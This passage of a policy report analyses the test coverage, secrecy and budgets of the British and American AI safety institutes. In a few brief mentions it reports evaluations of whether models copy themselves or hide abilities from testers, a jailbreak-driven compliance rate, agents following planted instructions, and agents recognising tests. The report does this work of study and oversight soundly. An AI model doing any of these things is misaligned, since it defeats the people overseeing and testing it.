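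Published evaluations are more direct evidence of what an institute works on than its name is. The table covers a sample of five prominent reports. It leaves out reports on a single subject, such as the British institute's May 2026 report on hacking, because they can't show what an institute has stopped covering. A topic counts as covered only if the report gives test results on it. Bias means unequal treatment of groups of people, and loss of control means an AI system acting in ways that people may be unable to stop or detect.

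| Report | Cyber | Chemical or biological | Loss of control | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute, five unnamed models, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both institutes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Both institutes, OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CAISI, DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| British institute, trends across more than 30 models, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

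Cyber appears in all five reports and bias in none, even before the renamings. When the British institute outlined its approach in February 2024, it did describe a small bias test, in which a chatbot's career advice varied with a person's class, sex and race. Counting that test would give bias one appearance before the change of name and none after. The overall pattern supports Ian Hogarth's claim that the institute had concentrated on security all along, although the institute also published societal research in papers that the table leaves out.

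The British institute covered the same three dangers under both names. Its December 2025 report included tests of whether models could copy themselves and whether they would hide their abilities from testers, so it was still studying loss of control.

The American change was larger. In 2024 the US institute published results from pre-release tests of American models, including tests of biological knowledge. A year later CAISI's main publication compared already released Chinese models with American ones. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely to follow instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI also tested for agreement with Chinese government narratives, which could count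 as a test of political bias but wouldn't detect discrimination against an applicant.

These are real safety findings, and the institute had already published methods for the planted-instruction test in January 2025, under its old name. The new remit seems to have changed which models and dangers the public hears about more than it changed the testers' techniques. But publications don't show everything CAISI tests, especially since the June 2026 ban on publishing its assessments.

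### What secrecy costs

There are good reasons to keep some of this work private. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent also lists the steps that amateurs get wrong. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, so a high score may mean only that the model has seen the answers. DARPA adds that capable agents can learn to recognise when they are being tested, and it wants tests that keep changing to stay ahead of them.

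The drawback is that nobody else can repeat the work. If testers mark a correct answer wrong or give the model a broken tool, outsiders can't notice. Two institutes might also report different results for the same model, and readers couldn't tell whether the model version, the questions or the marking had differed. Frequent changes to the tests make this worse, because even the original team can't compare this year's scores with last year's.

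Some of the secrecy protects nothing. Suppose an institute reports that a model completed 40 percent of its biology tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 17 to 69 percent if there were 10 tasks, and from about 33 to 47 percent if there were 200. The number of tasks would help readers judge the result and would be of no use to a terrorist. The same is true of human experts' scores and the number of attempts the model had. An institute could publish all of that, keep the questions secret, and let a second team with security clearance rerun the tests. The classified hacking tests that President Trump ordered in June 2026 could work this way too, but his order doesn't require anyone to repeat them.

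## Whether budgets follow the words

People who lobby over priority lists expect a new term to appear first in calls for proposals and later in budgets. New terms have reached a call for proposals at least once. DARPA's AI Forge report (2026) quotes the AI Action Plan's sentence on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, and universities had to pick one of those three topics when they applied. It is harder to tell whether the topics gained money they would not otherwise have had, partly because the sums governments announce can't simply be added together.

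### Counting rules

The totals below follow five rules.

1. Only money that a legislature has enacted or an agency has awarded counts. British departmental allocations count as enacted, because Parliament hardly ever changes them. Requests and promises appear in the table but stay out of the totals.
2. Sums for several years become yearly rates, with the money spread evenly. A sum with no stated period gets no rate and stays out of the totals.
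3. One pound equals $1.33, roughly the average for 2025.
4. No money counts twice. CAISI's $10 million is part of the $55 million for NIST's AI work that Federal Budget IQ reports, so the table gives the other $45 million its own row. AISI's grants don't count on top of its budget.
5. A programme that only partly fits the definition of safety funding counts towards the high total but not the low one.

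| Programme | Official term | Announced | Sum | Yearly rate | Status | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness in AI (NSF's share) | Fairness | 2019 | Up to $10m over 3 years | Up to $3.3m | Ended | Neither |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Safety | 2023 | $10.9m, partly philanthropic | No period | Awarded | Neither |
| TRAILS | Trustworthy | 2023 | $20m over 5 years | $4.0m | Awarded | High |
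| ReDDDoT | Responsible | 2024 | About $16m, partly philanthropic | No period | First competition held | Neither |
| CAISI | Safety, then standards | 2023 | $10m for fiscal 2026 | $10.0m | Enacted | Both |
| NIST's other AI work | Several | Fiscal 2026 | At least $45m | $45.0m | Enacted | High |
| CLARA | Assurance | 2026 | Up to $2m a team | No total | No public awards | Neither |
| AI Forge | Interpretability, control, robustness | 2025 | $40m | No period | No public awards | Neither |
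| AISI | Safety, then security | 2023 | £240m over 4 years | £60m ($79.8m) | Allocated | Both |
| AISI's increase | Security | 2026 | £120m | No period | Promised | Neither |
| Alignment Project | Alignment | 2025 | £27m, partly private | No period | First grants awarded | Neither |
| Responsible AI UK | Responsible | 2023 | £31m | No period | Awarded | Neither |
| Centre for AI Measurement | Assurance | 2026 | £10.5m over 4 years | £2.6m ($3.5m) | Contract signed | High |

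The low total for 2026 is about $90 million and the high total about $142 million. AISI accounts for 89 percent of the low total and CAISI for the rest. The American share is certainly an underestimate, since DARPA publishes no total for CLARA and NSF also pays for safety research through its general programmes.

The low total therefore goes entirely to two institutes that changed their names but kept nearly the same budgets. The programmes with newer labels, such as AI Forge, mostly can't be counted yet.

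### NIST's budget for fiscal 2027

The president's budget request for NIST is the best example of how funding for work described by a favoured term can grow while the organisation's overall budget shrinks. The figures, in millions of dollars, come from the June slides by Gates and Szakal.

| | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programmes | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
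| CAISI, within the laboratories | Not listed | 11.0 | 28.0 | Not listed |
| Help for manufacturers | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| Buildings and repairs | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Projects that members of Congress chose | 0.0 | 663.2 | 0.0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

The request would raise CAISI's budget by 155 percent and cut the laboratory programmes by 14 percent. Taking CAISI out of both laboratory figures shows what would happen to everyone else:

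843.9 − 11.0 = 832.9 and 729.2 − 28.0 = 701.2

The other laboratories would lose $131.7 million, or 16 percent. That is $7.75 for every dollar that CAISI gained.

This matters for safety because CAISI can't do all its work alone. Testing whether a model helps with nerve agents requires a chemist who knows where amateurs go wrong and a statistician who can say how many trials are enough. NIST employs such people elsewhere in its laboratories. CAISI would have more money but might have fewer of these colleagues to ask. The specialists it needs might avoid the largest cuts, because NIST planned to protect several fields besides AI, including cybersecurity, biotechnology and measurement services, but the slides don't show which teams would lose money.

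The White House's stated reasons for cutting NIST had little to do with AI. It complained of "wasteful spending" and a "radical climate agenda" at the agency (McKenzie, 2026, *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump*). Someone who read only the AI entries in the priority lists would have expected good news for NIST.

The request's headline 54 percent cut to NIST is also misleading, because most of it comes from removing $663.2 million in projects that members of Congress had picked. Excluding those projects, the cut would be $329.9 million, or 28 percent, and more than half of that would come from ending a $175 million programme that advises small manufacturers.

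House appropriators restored the manufacturing programme and so would give NIST more than the president requested, but its laboratories would get $3.8 million less than he requested. The House bill gives $1,000.0 million to the account that pays for the laboratories, but $274.6 million of that is for members' own projects. House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* also separates these projects from laboratory funding, which it puts at $119 million below the 2026 level.

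*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in April, asked House appropriators to fully fund NIST's AI work, including interpretability, testing, security and evaluation. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on May 13 by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). If Congress settled on the House's laboratory figure and still gave CAISI its $28.0 million, the other laboratories would have $697.4 million, slightly less than under the president's request.

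The Senate's draft includes $1.1 billion for NIST, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which gives no separate amount for CAISI. The $1.1 billion is more than the president requested but less than the House total. No version is law yet. Congress has frozen spending at last year's levels until December 11, as Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026) reports, and many Democrats would rather wait until they control both chambers in January.

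The previous year shows that a president's request can be a poor guide to what Congress enacts. For fiscal 2026 the president requested $3.9 billion for NSF and Congress enacted $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Congress also refused to cut NIST's research by $150 million, as the Senate Appropriations Committee noted at the time. Both examples are of Congress rejecting cuts, so they don't show that it would reject an increase for CAISI. The request is still good evidence that the president wanted a bigger testing centre inside a smaller NIST.

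### How long the money takes

The table measures the time from a change of wording to a change in money in three cases.

| Case | Change of wording | Change in money | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | July 23, 2025: the Action Plan calls for the programme | No public award by October 2026 | More than 14 months so far |
| AISI | February 14, 2025: "security" replaces "safety" | June 2025: a new settlement, with budgets that start in April 2026 | 4 months to the decision, over 13 to the money |
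| Responsible AI | January 20, 2025: Trump revokes Biden's AI order | April 18, 2025: NSF announces that it will end grants outside its priorities | 88 days |

DARPA and its partners took about six months to hold a workshop and another four or five to announce the AI Forge programme on June 1, 2026, which was not unusually slow. They probably saved time by using money they already had, since a programme that needed its own budget line could have waited until fiscal 2027 or later. Even so, universities had nothing to apply for in the first year of this official priority.

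AISI's funding settlement came only four months after its renaming, which makes the two look more closely linked than they were. The Treasury had begun the spending review before ministers chose the new name, and the review would have ended in June 2025 whatever the name. The settlement also brought a cut. The promised increase came in October 2026, 20 months after the renaming, and the incidents of that summer are a more likely reason for it.

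NSF was already ending grant awards in April 2025, but the White House didn't leave responsible AI out of a budget memo until that September. The cuts therefore came before the memo changed, but only about six weeks after early March, when NIST reportedly told its partners to drop the term "responsible AI". The starting date in the table is open to argument because it depends on which change in wording is counted.

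For comparison, Trump signed the order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, in November 2025. By late October 2026, about 11 months later, the Department of Energy had awarded $159 million to 12 of the mission's larger projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. The department had a head start because Congress had provided some money for the work before the order. The awards averaged $13.3 million, nearly nine times the most that a university could get in AI Forge's first round.

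In these few cases, cuts came faster than new programmes. An agency can end a grant with a letter, while a new programme needs a call for proposals, reviewers, a choice of winners and a signed contract. But only the executive branch can cut this quickly. When the president tried to cut NSF's funding by more than half through the ordinary budget process, Congress refused, and courts later restored some of the grants that agencies had ended on their own.

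Old terms can also outlast the officials who dislike them. The five-year award to TRAILS, the institute for "trustworthy" AI, should run until 2028 if NSF doesn't intervene. Whether agencies intervene in such awards may depend on new grant rules from the White House budget office, which Education Week reports would give political appointees more control over grants and restrict spending that conflicts with the administration's policy. Congress has blocked the rules until at least December 11, and the Senate's education bill doesn't appear to extend the block. If they take effect, a change of wording could affect existing grants more easily than it did in 2025.

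### Money without a priority, and priorities without money

Plenty of government funding doesn't depend on a priority list. Projects that individual members of Congress chose made up 36 percent of NIST's budget in 2026. There are smaller examples in safety research. DARPA launched CLARA under the word "assurance" five months after the White House left that word out of the AI paragraph in its budget memo. NSF funded interpretability research in 2023, when interpretability was only one item in a long list of desirable properties. In both cases, programme managers seem to have chosen the work because of a technical problem they already knew about.

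Some priorities also have very little money behind them. The Action Plan backed the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics shared computers and data for safety research and other work. The bill that the House passed for fiscal 2026 had $30 million for it, according to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, less than a fifth of the Genesis awards. McKenzie quotes a coalition of science groups that still described the resource as in "a small pilot phase" in 2026.

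The Pentagon release that gives no dates for AI Forge's $40 million, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, also dedicates $200 million to laboratories that researchers can program remotely. It says the $200 million starts in fiscal 2028 and runs across the Pentagon's multi-year spending plan. Neither sum is an award, but a university could plan more easily around the $200 million.

Officials can also attach a new word to money that was going to a subject anyway. In ExecutiveGov's account of the Genesis awards, one project "will use SI" to extract rare-earth elements, while another will "apply AI" to particle physics. "SI" presumably stands for super intelligence, the administration's new term. Nothing in the descriptions suggests the first project uses a more intelligent system than the second.

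### Compared with other spending on AI

The totals of $90 million to $142 million are small next to overall public spending on AI research. NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, put American government spending on AI research at roughly $3 billion a year in its fiscal 2025 figures. The American programmes in the table total $10 million to $59 million a year, or 0.3 to 2 percent of that. The real share is higher, because the table leaves out defence research and individual grants that NITRD counts.

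Britain spends a larger share of its public AI money on safety. In early 2026 UK Research and Innovation said it would put £1.6 billion into AI over four years, or £400 million a year, covering everything from basic research to business uses. AISI's £60 million is separate, and makes up about 13 percent of the combined total. That share would be smaller if the total included AI research in the health and defence ministries.

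Governments are considering much larger sums for other uses of AI. The president's defence request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is more than 1,600 times the $28.0 million he requested for CAISI. Both figures are requests, and the $46 billion depends on a separate budget package that House appropriators have called "risky and uncoordinated". But even 1 percent of the $46 billion would be several times the combined cost of all the programmes in the table.

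Private donors work on about the same scale as governments. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder later renamed Coefficient Giving, said it would spend about $40 million over five months on technical AI safety research, equal to four years of CAISI's budget. The money was for research on problems such as deceptive models and hidden flaws, not for policy work or government testing, so its scope was narrower than the table's. Adding philanthropic and public money together would count some of it twice, because Open Philanthropy helped pay for NSF's safety programme and other donors contribute to the Alignment Project.

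Company spending is probably larger than either, but no leading AI company publishes a figure that outsiders can check. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, but that sum excludes the company's internal work. If a hypothetical company employed 100 safety researchers and each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, it would spend $100 million a year, more than the table's low total for two countries. Real costs could be well above or below that.

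Definitions also matter more for companies than for governments. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell. Some would count all of that work as safety spending, while others would count only research that the company would not have needed for the product. Companies' promises are no easier to check. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control very advanced AI. Fortune reported the next year that the team had never received it.

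These comparisons also show limits to what a government can achieve by changing a word. If companies already employ most of the people who can do interpretability research, a small public programme may have to hire them away or train new ones. The programme could still matter a great deal for university researchers and for subjects that companies avoid.

### What a causal test would need

A proper test would start with individual awards, because programme titles hide relabelling. Researchers would record what agencies obligated for several years before and after a priority list changed. They would sort the awards by what each project does, ideally without knowing its date or seeing the official keywords. They would also need a comparison topic that resembled the named topic before the change but never got onto the list.

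Let N₀ and N₁ be yearly spending on the named topic before and after the change, and U₀ and U₁ the same for the topic left out. The simplest estimate of the list's effect is

(N₁ − N₀) − (U₁ − U₀)

Suppose awards for interpretability rise from $20 million to $35 million after a government lists it as a priority. Over the same years, awards for watermarking AI-generated images, which isn't on the list, rise from $20 million to $30 million. The estimated effect of the list is then $5 million, because the other $10 million looks like general growth in AI research. This estimate works only if awards for the two topics would have grown by the same amount without the list, so researchers would need data from several earlier years to check whether they had been moving together.

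That $5 million might not be new safety funding either. If the agency took it from research on robustness, total safety funding did not grow. Researchers would therefore also have to track funding for neighbouring topics, including those with older names. Chance would also be a problem with so few awards, since one $3 million grant in the wrong year would cancel most of the estimated effect.

The hardest problem is that officials often name a topic because they already intend to fund it. DARPA had been paying for research on explanation and robustness for years before the Action Plan put it in charge of a programme on them. If its managers had already planned something like AI Forge, the plan described funding that would have come without it. Early budget drafts, or messages between DARPA and the people who wrote the plan, would help show whether the wording or the intention to fund came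 first.

In the summer of 2026, the White House may have accidentally created a useful test of whether priority lists affect spending. Its July memo on research budgets left out interpretability and control, while its August strategy for national security kept them. If the lists affect spending, funding for these topics should fare better at defence agencies than at NSF, starting with the fiscal 2028 budget. Researchers could compare the share of AI awards each agency gives to these topics, so that a general cut at NSF wouldn't distort the result. The first useful figures probably won't exist before 2029, and the comparison would fail if the White House changed the lists again before then.
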